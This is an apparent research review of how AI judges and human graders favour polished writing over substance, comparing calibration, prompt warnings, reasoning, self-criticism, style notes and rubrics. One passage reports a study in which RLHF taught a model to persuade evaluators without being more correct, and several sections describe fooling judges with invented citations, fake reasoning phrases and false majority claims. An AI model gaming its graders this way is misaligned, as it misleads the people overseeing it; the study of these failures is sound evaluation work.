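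Adding more graders doesn't remove a bias they share, and neither does averaging several AI judges. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how consistently people rated written answers, on a scale where 1 means that differences between the answers explain all the variation in the ratings. The reliability was 0.241 for one person's ratings and 0.738 for the average of about nine people's ratings. Any shared preference counts as reliable on this measure, including one for long answers.

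Calibration therefore moves a judge towards the graders' bias, which may be smaller or larger than the judge's own, or in the opposite direction. If the *Polyrating* estimates are accurate, a perfect fit would reduce the reward for length only from 48 points to 41. It would improve the judge by turning its reward for repetition into a small penalty. But it would also turn a slight penalty for readability into a reward of 11 points, adding a preference for one kind of polish while reducing another.

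### Would better graders solve the problem?

Most of these grades came from casual users and paid online workers. One could reply that experts with enough time and training, and a warning about fluent writing, would grade better.

Experts grade differently from general readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American writing programmes and 516 general readers, also graduates, to compare short literary passages by people and by AI models, without saying which were which. When the models had only a prompt, the writers' odds of choosing the AI passage for its quality were about one eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. The general readers' odds were 1.82 to 1 in favour of AI. The writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against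 0.08.

A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), looked at the reasons readers gave. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. These results show that a calibration set graded by the public can teach a judge the opposite preference from a set graded by specialists. They can't show how the two groups would grade an argument, because style is part of the substance of fiction.

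The gap between experts and other graders appears outside fiction too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports how closely graders of news summaries agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 among experts, depending on the criterion, and from 0.48 to 0.51 among online workers, but never exceeded 0.25 between the two groups. The workers were thus fairly consistent with one another but applied a different standard from the experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), online workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy.

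Experts can still be influenced by surface features, though. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's complete works, the expert writers preferred the AI passages as well, with odds of 1.87 to 1. The training removed many of the clichés typical of AI prose. Clichés and similar features statistically explained about 16% of the link between how recognisable an AI passage was and how much the experts disliked it. The new passages may have been better, or the experts may earlier have been reacting partly to familiar signs of machine writing. The law professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues tended to prefer longer answers.

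The evidence on whether more time improves people's judgment is mixed. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time judged the relevance and trustworthiness of material better than those in a hurry. But in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent checking claims had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.099). The two results are compatible because people who choose to spend longer may be struggling with harder claims. The low correlation therefore doesn't mean that cutting their time would be harmless.

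Time may also matter less than the form of the task. The annotators in *JudgmentBench* (2026) took a median of 4.73 minutes to grade with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare two texts, but the comparisons recovered the intended order of quality far better. However, about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. The better texts in this test were usually longer, so it is unclear how often the annotators recognised quality rather than length.

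*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows that even careful graders can become less reliable when a model has learned what persuades people. The evaluators practised on warm-up questions and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people approve. The evaluators approved the trained model's answers more often, although the answers were correct no more often, and the evaluators' error rate rose.

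*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends warning graders to put accuracy before fluency, but does not test this. Hosking and colleagues likewise suggest that precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable graders could reduce part of the problem. A direct test would give the same conflict pairs to graders with and without the warning. It should also include pairs in which the deeper text is more polished, to check whether the warning makes graders suspicious of good writing.

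### When an average represents nobody

Experts also disagree with one another about what depth is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists grade 360 AI answers to mental health questions on eight qualities. Although the psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric and had practised together for 90 minutes, the reliability of their grades ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

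The lowest figure was for whether the answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave a high grade only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Another thought it enough that the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2. The average is 3, which matches neither standard. A judge trained on the averages would learn to give a 3 to answers that one expert considers adequate and the other deficient.

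This kind of disagreement affects the line between polish and depth. One psychiatrist considered a standard disclaimer essential, while another considered it optional. The third cared especially about warmth, because a cold but safe answer might discourage someone from seeking help. For this psychiatrist, tone was part of the substance, though it would be polish in a legal analysis.

Experts may not be able to explain their own standards fully either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model reproduce the scores nine experts had given to business proposals. Before any adjustment, the model matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The researchers then edited the model with information about each expert. When they added the expert's stated criteria to a description of their background, accuracy fell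 for seven of the nine, in one case by 13 percentage points. The experts had written down their criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalising. A stronger model might also make better use of the same descriptions.

Averaging works better when the graders are looking for the same thing. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether short clinical answers were correct, and combining several opinions settled most cases. Averaging such grades removes slips by individual physicians. But it also makes an AI judge look better compared with people because, as *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out, an average varies less than one expert's grades.

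Keeping the individual grades lets a developer tell these situations apart. If two graders differ by similar amounts in both directions, averaging is reasonable. If one is always stricter about the same feature, the developer has to decide which standard the judge should follow, because it can't be calculated.

### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression and asked it to reason towards a ruling. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the Court's and graded how comprehensively it carried out each of four legal steps. Three AI judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) did the same.

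The AI judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But each judge's grades correlated only weakly with the students' average grade (0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were more consistent with a pattern they shared than with human judgment.

Their conclusion needs some qualification, because the students' grades were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Almost all the grades were near the top of the scale, and that clustering lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa. Noisy grades also limit how closely any judge can agree with them. If one student's reliability is roughly 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a judge that measured quality perfectly would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation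 of 0.33 is less poor by that standard, but Claude's 0.16 is still low.

The pattern also disappeared for conciseness, where the AI judges agreed with one another no better than the students did. Both groups ranked the three prompts that Raina and colleagues tested in the same order. The judges were good enough to choose the best prompt, but not to replace the students' grade for a particular piece of reasoning.

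The students and the AI judges also disagreed about where GPT-5.4 was weakest. The students thought it fell furthest short on proportionality, the step that weighs the restriction against its purpose. For two of the three prompts, the AI judges gave their lowest grades to an earlier step, whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. An analysis can go through every required step and still miss a practical consideration behind the Court's ruling. In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the researchers note that GPT-5.4 missed one such consideration, that staff could not reasonably check large quantities of loose pages for hidden messages.

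The health chatbot study, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, found a similar split. Its two AI judges agreed with each other, but human graders took off far more for missing information and subtle factual errors. A developer therefore can't use a second AI judge to check whether the first has lost its preference for polish.

### How the agreement rate can favour the wrong fix

Even if the human grades are entirely right, the agreement rate can still mislead, because conflict pairs are usually rare. Good writers tend to think clearly and present their ideas well. Suppose the deeper text is also the more polished one in 90% of the pairs in a calibration set, and the other 10% are conflict pairs. If a judge is right on a share *a* of the ordinary pairs and a share *k* of the conflict pairs, and *c* is the proportion of conflict pairs, its agreement rate is:

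$$\text{agreement} = (1-c)\,a + c\,k$$

The table compares a judge before any adjustment with the same judge after two possible fixes. The last column shows what would happen if conflict pairs made up half the set.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Conflict pairs | Agreement, 10% conflict | Agreement, 50% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 20% | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Fix A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
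| Fix B | 88% | 60% | 85.2% | 74.0% |

A developer who looks only at agreement on the original set would choose fix A. But fix A did not reduce the preference for polish, and the judge still picks the shallow, polished text in four out of five conflict pairs. Fix B tripled the judge's success on those pairs and lowered its agreement on the ordinary ones by two points. Fix A has higher overall agreement until conflict pairs make up about 15% of the set.

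Small calibration sets make the choice harder. A set of 200 pairs with the same proportions contains only 20 conflict pairs. Fix A would get about 175 of the 200 right and fix B about 170, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 20 conflict pairs, fix A would get about 4 right and fix B about 12.

Real preference data can behave in much the same way. *Style over Substance* (2026) tries to predict 1,625 human choices between descriptions of emotions without using their content. A predictor based only on the length of each description was right 56.1% of the time. Adding which model wrote each description raised overall accuracy to 65.8%, but lowered it from 18.8% to 9.8% on pairs where people chose the description from the model that usually lost. Low accuracy on these pairs is partly built in, because they are by definition exceptions to the usual pattern.

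Adding conflict pairs helps only if their labels are right. Suppose the human graders choose the polished text in 60% of conflict pairs, and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. Agreement with them would then rank judges in reverse order of accuracy on these pairs: 56% for the judge with fix A (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6), 48% for the one with fix B, and 40% for a judge that always chose the deeper text.

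A calibration set needs conflict pairs whose correct answer doesn't depend on a grader's general impression. A developer can create them by removing a step from an argument or planting a factual error, then polishing the damaged version and having experts confirm that the original is still deeper. With about 100 such pairs, the developer can measure a judge's success rate on them to within roughly 10 percentage points. Some pairs should be left out when adjusting the judge and used to test it afterwards.

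The set also needs ordinary pairs, to detect over-correction. The developer should report the results for ordinary and conflict pairs separately. If an overall figure is necessary, it should weight the two groups by how often they occur in the texts the judge will grade, because the set contains a larger share of conflict pairs than those texts do.

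## Instructions that tell the judge to disregard style

The easiest way to correct a judge is to change its instructions. People decide that a feature such as headings or slang shouldn't count, and the developer writes that rule into the prompt. The developer doesn't need access to the model's weights, and needs human grades only to check the result.

The prompt can warn the judge about polish, or make it reason before giving a verdict. The judge can also criticise its own verdict in a second pass, or read another model's notes on the text's style. All of these can improve accuracy, but a judge told to disregard polish may start to penalise polished writing.

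### A warning in the prompt

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) explicitly told two AI judges not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, or informal or non-standard English. The researchers wrote good answers to 60 questions, split equally between mathematics, programming and essays on social topics. They then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in slang, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, aiming to keep the content the same.

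The judges still marked essays down for style. On a scale of 1 to 10, Llama 3.3 70B deducted an average of 1.90 points for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammar errors. Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30 respectively. Most deductions in mathematics and programming were close to zero.

These results show that a bias remained after the warning, but not how much the warning helped, because Jadhav and colleagues did not run the same prompt without it. Some of the deductions may also have been fair, since it is hard to turn a formal argument into slang without losing precision, and the only human grades came from the researchers. The difference between subjects is still informative. A judge that has to ignore wording can check the result of a maths answer, but an essay has no single result to check.

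A warning about one feature also may not stop a judge from favouring a related one. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B compared artificial job interviews and chose the one that seemed less likely to be AI-generated. The prompt told them to ignore the length of the conversation. The judges slightly preferred shorter interviews but clearly favoured interviews in which each speaker's turns were longer. De Baer and colleagues did not test the judges without the instruction, so the judges might have preferred long turns anyway. The preference may also reflect how the interviews were generated, because one of the two methods won far more often and the analysis of length did not account for this.

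The benefit of a warning varied greatly across studies that compared prompts with and without one. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, paired correct answers to maths problems, given only as a final number, with incorrect answers that showed full working. Llama 3.1 70B chose the correct answer 56.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 57.6% with a prompt that told it to avoid specific biases.

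Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had more success with newer judges. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, with 500 examples of each. For three new tests, they had a language model make the wrong answer more impressive and the right one plainer. The wrong answer might cite an invented study, sound completely certain, or set out its working in textbook format, while the right one might sound casual or unsure.

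The standard prompt already told the judge to focus on factual correctness and avoid any bias. The warning named the particular bias and explained it, for example by pointing out that a citation does not make an answer correct. For false authority, the warning raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, gpt-oss-120b's from 71.2% to 82.8%, and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%.

All three judges did slightly worse with the warning about formatting, but the differences were only four, three and two answers out of 500 and could easily be chance. There was also little to correct, because even Gemma had chosen the right answer 91.2% of the time without a warning. Some of the remaining errors may have been arithmetic mistakes, which advice about formatting wouldn't fix. False authority left much more room for improvement. An invented citation is also partly content, because it makes a false claim,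 and the warning may have prompted the judge to question it.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes its response one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. Reasons that a judge gives after its verdict therefore cannot change the verdict, so many prompts ask the judge to analyse both texts step by step before choosing.

In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik measured how this affects the preference for Markdown. He used answers to 50 questions in five subjects, each in a Markdown version and a plain prose version with the same content. The judges saw every pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose, so it ranges from −1 (the judge always chose plain prose) to +1 (always Markdown).

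Two people also chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. The table shows how often they and the judges picked Markdown in those pairs, and each judge's bias score on the full set under a simple prompt.

| Grader | Bias score, full set | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
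| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | – | 57% |

The human figure is a rough guide because one of the two people was Soumik himself, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. But the gap between 57% and Gemini Pro's 97% is too large for these problems to explain.

Reasoning before judging reduced Gemini Pro's bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. If Claude declared no ties, a score of 0.49 means it still chose Markdown about three times as often as plain prose.

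Agreement with people did not follow these changes in style bias. On 400 pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences, Claude's agreement rate rose from 58.0% to 65.2% when it reasoned first. Gemini Pro's hardly changed, from 66.0% to 66.2%, although its style bias fell by nearly as much as Claude's. Most of Claude's improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with style. Claude declared 98 ties with the simple prompt and only 14 with reasoning. A tie counts as correct only if people also called the pair a tie, so a judge can raise its agreement rate just by declaring fewer ties.

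A combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with people but did not reduce its style bias. The prompt asked the judge to reason and to score both answers on five criteria, and it ran each comparison in both orders, recording a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. Claude's agreement rose to 69.5%, 11.5 points higher than with the simple prompt, as 69 verdicts were corrected and 23 correct ones became wrong. Yet its style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Gemini Pro's was 0.74 and Llama's 0.35, both close to their original values. Agreement can rise without a fall in style bias because conflict pairs can be rare in ordinary preference data. One of the five criteria was clarity, which may also have led the judges to reward Markdown again.

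The longer prompts also seem to have created or strengthened a preference for length. Soumik tested this on 50 pairs in which the longer answer mostly added filler. GPT-4o was almost neutral with the simple prompt, at −0.04, but moved to +0.26 when it reasoned first and +0.28 with the combined prompt. Claude went from −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer, to +0.06 and then +0.14. With so few pairs, Claude's change could be partly chance. (One passage of the paper says that all the models preferred concise answers, but its tables show that three of the five preferred longer ones.)

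Results on a harder set, LLMBar, again depended on the prompt. In each of its pairs, one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. When Claude reasoned first, its accuracy rose from 74.0% to 87.0%, which suggests a real improvement in recognising substance. The combined prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, even though it raised Llama's agreement on the ordinary chatbot pairs by 4.5 points. Part of that drop comes from the prompt's rule about ties, because a tie is always wrong on these pairs.

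An average can also hide biases in opposite directions. GPT-4o's small overall score of +0.10 combines +0.40 on factual questions with −0.45 on creative writing, where it preferred plain prose. An instruction to give Markdown less credit would correct the bias on factual questions but worsen the one on creative writing. Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, or making the formatting uniform before judging, but did not test either.

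In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges built on models that reason at length by default gave consistent verdicts 83.5% of the time in a test of bias towards wordiness, compared with 73.9% for judges that did not reason. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, found that reasoning mainly helped smaller models. Models with around 30 billion parameters gained little, and the paper suggests that reasoning may amplify their biases.

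The appearance of reasoning can also act as polish. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted phrases such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers. These phrases contained no argument, but they made reasoning models more likely to choose the answer that followed. When the prompt falsely claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one set fell from 73% to 37%. Reasoning before a verdict can lead a judge towards a misleading cue.

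### A second look at the verdict

A judge can also give its verdict first and check it for bias afterwards. In the version that Yin and colleagues tested, the model sees the question, both answers, its earlier choice and a description of one bias. It explains step by step whether that bias influenced the choice. It then reads its own analysis and chooses again, without ever being told which answer is right.

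This helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which became slightly more likely to change its verdict when the answers swapped places. The table shows the average accuracy of the three judges on the four biases closest to polish. The last column is for a separate bias detector trained by Yang and colleagues.

| Feature of the wrong answer | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-criticism | Trained detector |
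|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Confident tone | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 92.5% |
| Greater length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 94.8% |

Self-criticism did better than warnings on formatting and length, but worse on authority. Claude made 106 errors on the authority pairs with the standard prompt. A warning corrected 62 of them, and self-criticism corrected 28. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The wrong answer described the link with vaccination that the paper had claimed, and the right answer was a rather hesitant statement that there was no link. In its self-criticism, Claude recognised that the paper was fraudulent but still found no bias, because the wrong answer seemed to address the question more directly.

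Naming the bias in the prompt helped more than asking about bias in general. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced it, accuracy on the length pairs rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named the bias. On authority, the general question raised accuracy by 2.0 points and the specific one by 5.6. The general question missed most of the benefit for these two kinds of polish, though the researchers consider it nearly as effective as the specific one, and for some of the other five biases it was. A developer therefore has to know what kind of polish sways the judge before asking about it.

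The larger problem is that the polished answer was always the wrong one in the test's pairs on authority, confidence and formatting. A judge that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on those pairs.

Suppose a judge can identify the right answer in 80% of pairs and has to guess in the rest. The next table shows its accuracy under three ways of guessing, on pairs like these and on mirrored pairs where the polished answer is right.

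| When unsure, the judge picks | Right answer is plain | Right answer is polished |
|---|---|---|
| The polished answer | 80% | 100% |
| The plain answer | 100% | 80% |
| Either one at random | 90% | 90% |

A warning that made the judge switch from guessing "polished" to guessing "plain" would raise its score on the first kind of pair by 20 points, but it would only reverse the judge's bias without improving its accuracy overall. The difference between the two columns reveals the bias, while the average over both kinds of pair hides it because it is 90% in every row.

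Yin and colleagues did not include mirrored pairs for these biases. They note that self-criticism never turned one of Claude's correct verdicts on authority into an error, and take this as evidence against over-correction. But in these pairs, penalising citations would only move the judge towards the right answer, so over-correction could not show up as an error. The warnings also leave room for over-correction, because they prohibit favouring a polished answer or penalising a plain one, but not penalising a polished one.

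Yang and colleagues found a similar over-correction in a simplified version of their bias detector, a separate model that critiques a judge's verdicts. They gave judges the same questions with neutral and biased versions of the answers, and labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right about the neutral version but wrong about the biased one. A larger reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each case. The researchers used the roughly 1,670 analyses that reached the correct label to train detectors of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. If the detector reports a bias, the judge reads its analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

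The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges on the length pairs by an average of 37 points. Llama 3.1 70B, which a warning had barely helped, went from 56.2% to 94.0%. GPT-4o improved from 71.6% to 76.4% when it saw only whether the detector had found a bias, and to 91.2% when it saw the full analysis. Some of this gain may come from a second opinion on the maths, because the detector compares the two answers as well as looking for bias.

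The simplified detector gave only a yes-or-no label. It did well on the original length pairs, where the shorter answer was always right, but its accuracy fell to zero on new pairs where the longer answer was always right. It had learned to call a verdict biased whenever the judge chose the longer answer. The detector that wrote out its analysis stayed accurate on the new pairs, so training it to give reasons seems to have protected it from this shortcut.

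Even that detector transferred unevenly. Yang and colleagues had used only maths problems to train it to recognise bias towards length, but it also raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 71.2% to 79.6%. It did worse on kinds of bias that were not in its training data. When Yin and colleagues tested it on authority, confidence and formatting, it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases, including formatting for all three judges.

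Another possibility is to have an ordinary model from a different developer check the verdict. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen judge's reasoning to a second model, which made the final decision. They tested misleading cues such as claims of expert support or majority opinion, but not formatting. When the cue was expert support, accuracy rose from 66.5% with the Qwen judge alone to 82.8% with GPT-4o as the second model. When the user expressed a preference for the wrong answer, GPT-4o lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%, while GLM-5 raised it to 89.0%.

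The model that best resists a bias may not be the best auditor. On questions containing a false claim of majority support, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time when it answered alone, but only 40.0% when it reviewed the Qwen judge's reasoning. A well-written argument for the wrong answer seems able to persuade an auditor that would have answered correctly alone. Wang and colleagues did not tell the auditors to look for bias because they thought a warning could create the opposite bias.

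They also expected a model to be too ready to accept its own reasoning. Yin and colleagues tested something close to this by telling Claude that the verdict under review came from another model. Accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points on any of the seven biases. This result is compatible with the expectation, since Yin's critic saw only the earlier choice and not the reasoning behind it. A second pass may therefore work better if the judge doesn't reread its original argument.

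### Notes on style from another model

The methods so far rely on the judge to separate style from substance. A developer can instead have another model describe the text's style and give the judge that description along with the text. Ji and colleagues tested this approach with SciStyleBench. Unlike the test by Yin and colleagues, theirs can detect over-correction.

The researchers took 600 ideas from research papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, such as by making the idea wordier, more visionary or more confident. Others removed the supporting substance, introduced a flaw in the logic or added useful detail. The rest combined such changes, for example by removing an idea's substance and adding grand claims about its novelty. The judges scored all 9,000 versions under three conditions: with no background material, with papers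 from the same field, and with papers retrieved for each idea.

The table gives averages for four general-purpose judges across the three conditions. The SBI measures sensitivity to style, the SRR measures success at recognising substance, and the AWR measures success on conflict pairs.

| Method | SBI (lower is better) | SRR (higher is better) | AWR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
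| Prompt to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes from a general model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes from a trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The ideal SBI is probably a little above zero. Two annotators checked a sample of the style-only rewrites and thought about one in ten had changed the apparent quality of the idea. The index also includes clarity scores, which should depend partly on presentation. With direct judging, style moved the clarity score by 1.185. If the five qualities count equally, clarity accounts for about 0.24 of the SBI of 0.566.

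Asking the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring made little difference on average, but it helped some models and hurt others, even within the same family. With the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's win rate on conflict pairs rose from 57% to 77%, while the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 90% to 77%.

Notes from a general language model had a much stronger effect. Each note included the name of the text's style, an estimate of how far it departed from neutral writing, and instructions for the judge on how to avoid being influenced by it. The deeper text won 85% of conflict pairs, up from 55%, but the judges' sensitivity to style also rose, from 0.566 to 0.999.

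These two results are compatible if the judges had started to penalise polish. Suppose a judge gives a plain idea 6 points and a polished version of the same idea 7. After reading a note about exaggerated language, it still gives the plain version 6 but gives the polished version 4. A one-point bonus for polish has become a two-point penalty. The penalty helps on conflict pairs, where only the shallow text is polished, but a sound idea written in the same style would lose just as many points.

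With the notes, Qwen3.5-4B won every conflict pair, up from 90%, but its success at recognising substance fell from 80% to 50% and its SBI doubled from 0.639 to 1.279. One reason may be that the notes led the model to treat useful detail as wordiness and mark down enriched ideas for being longer. Ji and colleagues also interpret the pattern as over-correction and suggest that the notes were inaccurate or too forceful. Random scoring would not have won every conflict pair, though it could also have raised the SBI.

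The trained extractor writes the same kind of note, but it learns from the effect that its notes have on a judge. During training, one copy of the judge receives a correct description of the style and another receives the extractor's description. The training reduces the difference between the scores that the two copies are likely to give:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_T(y)\,\|\,P_S(y)\right)\right]$$

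Here *P_T* is the probability distribution of the judge's output *y* with the correct description, and *P_S* is the distribution with the extractor's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions are identical. The extractor is a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on 2,000 examples, and the judge doesn't change.

The extractor improved all three measures on average, but the results varied by judge. The next table shows each judge's average before and after it received the extractor's notes.

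| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 → 0.379 | 0.800 → 0.890 | 0.900 → 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.979 → 0.624 | 0.143 → 0.570 | 0.117 → 0.943 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 → 0.506 | 0.457 → 0.883 | 0.567 → 0.867 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 → 0.494 | 0.617 → 0.693 | 0.633 → 0.833 |

The two smaller judges became less sensitive to style, while the two larger ones became more sensitive. All four got better at recognising substance. The larger judges may have changed partly because they began to use more of the scale. A judge that gives most ideas nearly the same score will have a low SBI and many ties, and ties count as misses in the other two measures. If it spreads its scores out, differences in substance become visible, but so do differences in style. A direct comparison of the sizes of these two effects would help, but the three measures don't provide one.

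The extractor's advantage may also depend on the test, because its training data contained versions of ideas like those in the benchmark, with the same kinds of exaggeration and padding. Similarly, the bias detector of Yang and colleagues did well on familiar biases but made judges worse on formatting. An extractor that detects grand claims in research proposals might not detect that an essay lists references without using them.

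OpenReviewer, the paper-reviewing judge, combined a very low SBI with zero on the other two measures only when the prompt included papers from the same field. Its scores then became nearly identical, which Ji and colleagues call score collapse. Without background material, it had an SBI of 0.494 and won 61% of conflict pairs.

OpenReviewer still failed every comparison of substance and every conflict pair after two corrections that appeared to fix its style bias. A prompt to consider style lowered its SBI from 0.078 to 0.008, and notes from a general model lowered it to 0.006, the lowest value in the study. Even with the trained extractor, it recognised the better text in only 2% of substance pairs and 3% of conflict pairs. When the background consisted of papers retrieved for each idea, the extractor raised those figures to 56% and 74%, with an SBI of 0.280.

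## Rubrics that divide quality into separate criteria

A warning about polish tells a judge what to ignore, while a rubric tells it what to look for. Instead of turning one general impression into a grade, the judge scores the text on several named criteria, and a formula combines the scores. Usually the total is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here *s_k* is the score on criterion *k*, and *w_k* is that criterion's weight. If polish alone changes the score on each criterion by Δ_k, it changes the total by the sum of *w_k*Δ_k over all criteria. A developer can therefore limit style bias by giving presentation its own criterion with a small weight. This works only if polish doesn't also affect the scores for substance, which depends largely on how the developer words the criteria.

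### One answer under three rubrics

Suppose a school introduced free breakfasts and its test scores rose the next year. The question is whether the breakfasts caused the rise. One answer reads: "The breakfasts clearly drove this remarkable improvement. While confounding factors must always be weighed carefully, the robust gains reveal a profound link between nutrition and learning." The answer mentions confounding factors (other possible causes) but doesn't name any, and its conclusion doesn't account for them.

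The table shows how this answer might fare under three kinds of rubric.

| Kind of rubric | What the judge reads | Likely score | Where polish can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad criterion | "Depth, 1 to 5" | 3 or 4 | The judge decides what depth means, and academic vocabulary can pass for it |
| Described levels | "2: ignores other causes. 3: considers other causes. 4: explains how another cause could have raised the scores" | 3 | A passing mention can count as "considers" |
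| Yes/no checks for this question | "Names a specific other cause, such as a stronger year group." "Proposes a comparison with schools that had no free breakfasts" | 0 out of 2 | Hardly anywhere, unless a check is as loose as "addresses confounding factors" |

A plainer answer might say only, "Not necessarily. That year's pupils may just have been stronger." It would pass one of the two checks and beat the polished answer, although a judge scoring "depth" from 1 to 5 might give it a 2. However, someone who understands the question has to write new checks for every task.

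### Whether splitting the grade helps

Dividing a grade into more parts has not reliably brought AI judges closer to human graders. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared several ways of giving a judge a rubric. It tested them on material that experts had already graded: school essays, chatbot answers to harmful requests, answers to specialist biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier.

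In the simplest method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. To split the grade, the researchers had a model break the rubric for essays and harmful requests into weighted criteria and subcriteria. For the biology questions and DNA orders, the judge instead checked one listed item at a time. The researchers also tried improving the prompt automatically, either by having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail or by using DSPy, a program that tried different prompts and kept whichever did best on artificial practice examples.

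The table shows GPT-4.1's average error, which is the gap between its score and the experts' as a percentage of the scale.

| Material | Single rubric | Split into criteria or items | Rubric rewritten by a model | Prompt optimised by DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology questions | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
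| DNA orders | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

The study's main result, that a single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from a comparison with weaker judge models that used the same rubric. Error was 9 points lower than with GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders, and 25 points lower than with Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, on the harmful requests. Because every judge in the study used a rubric, these figures show the benefit of using a stronger judge rather than the benefit of using a rubric.

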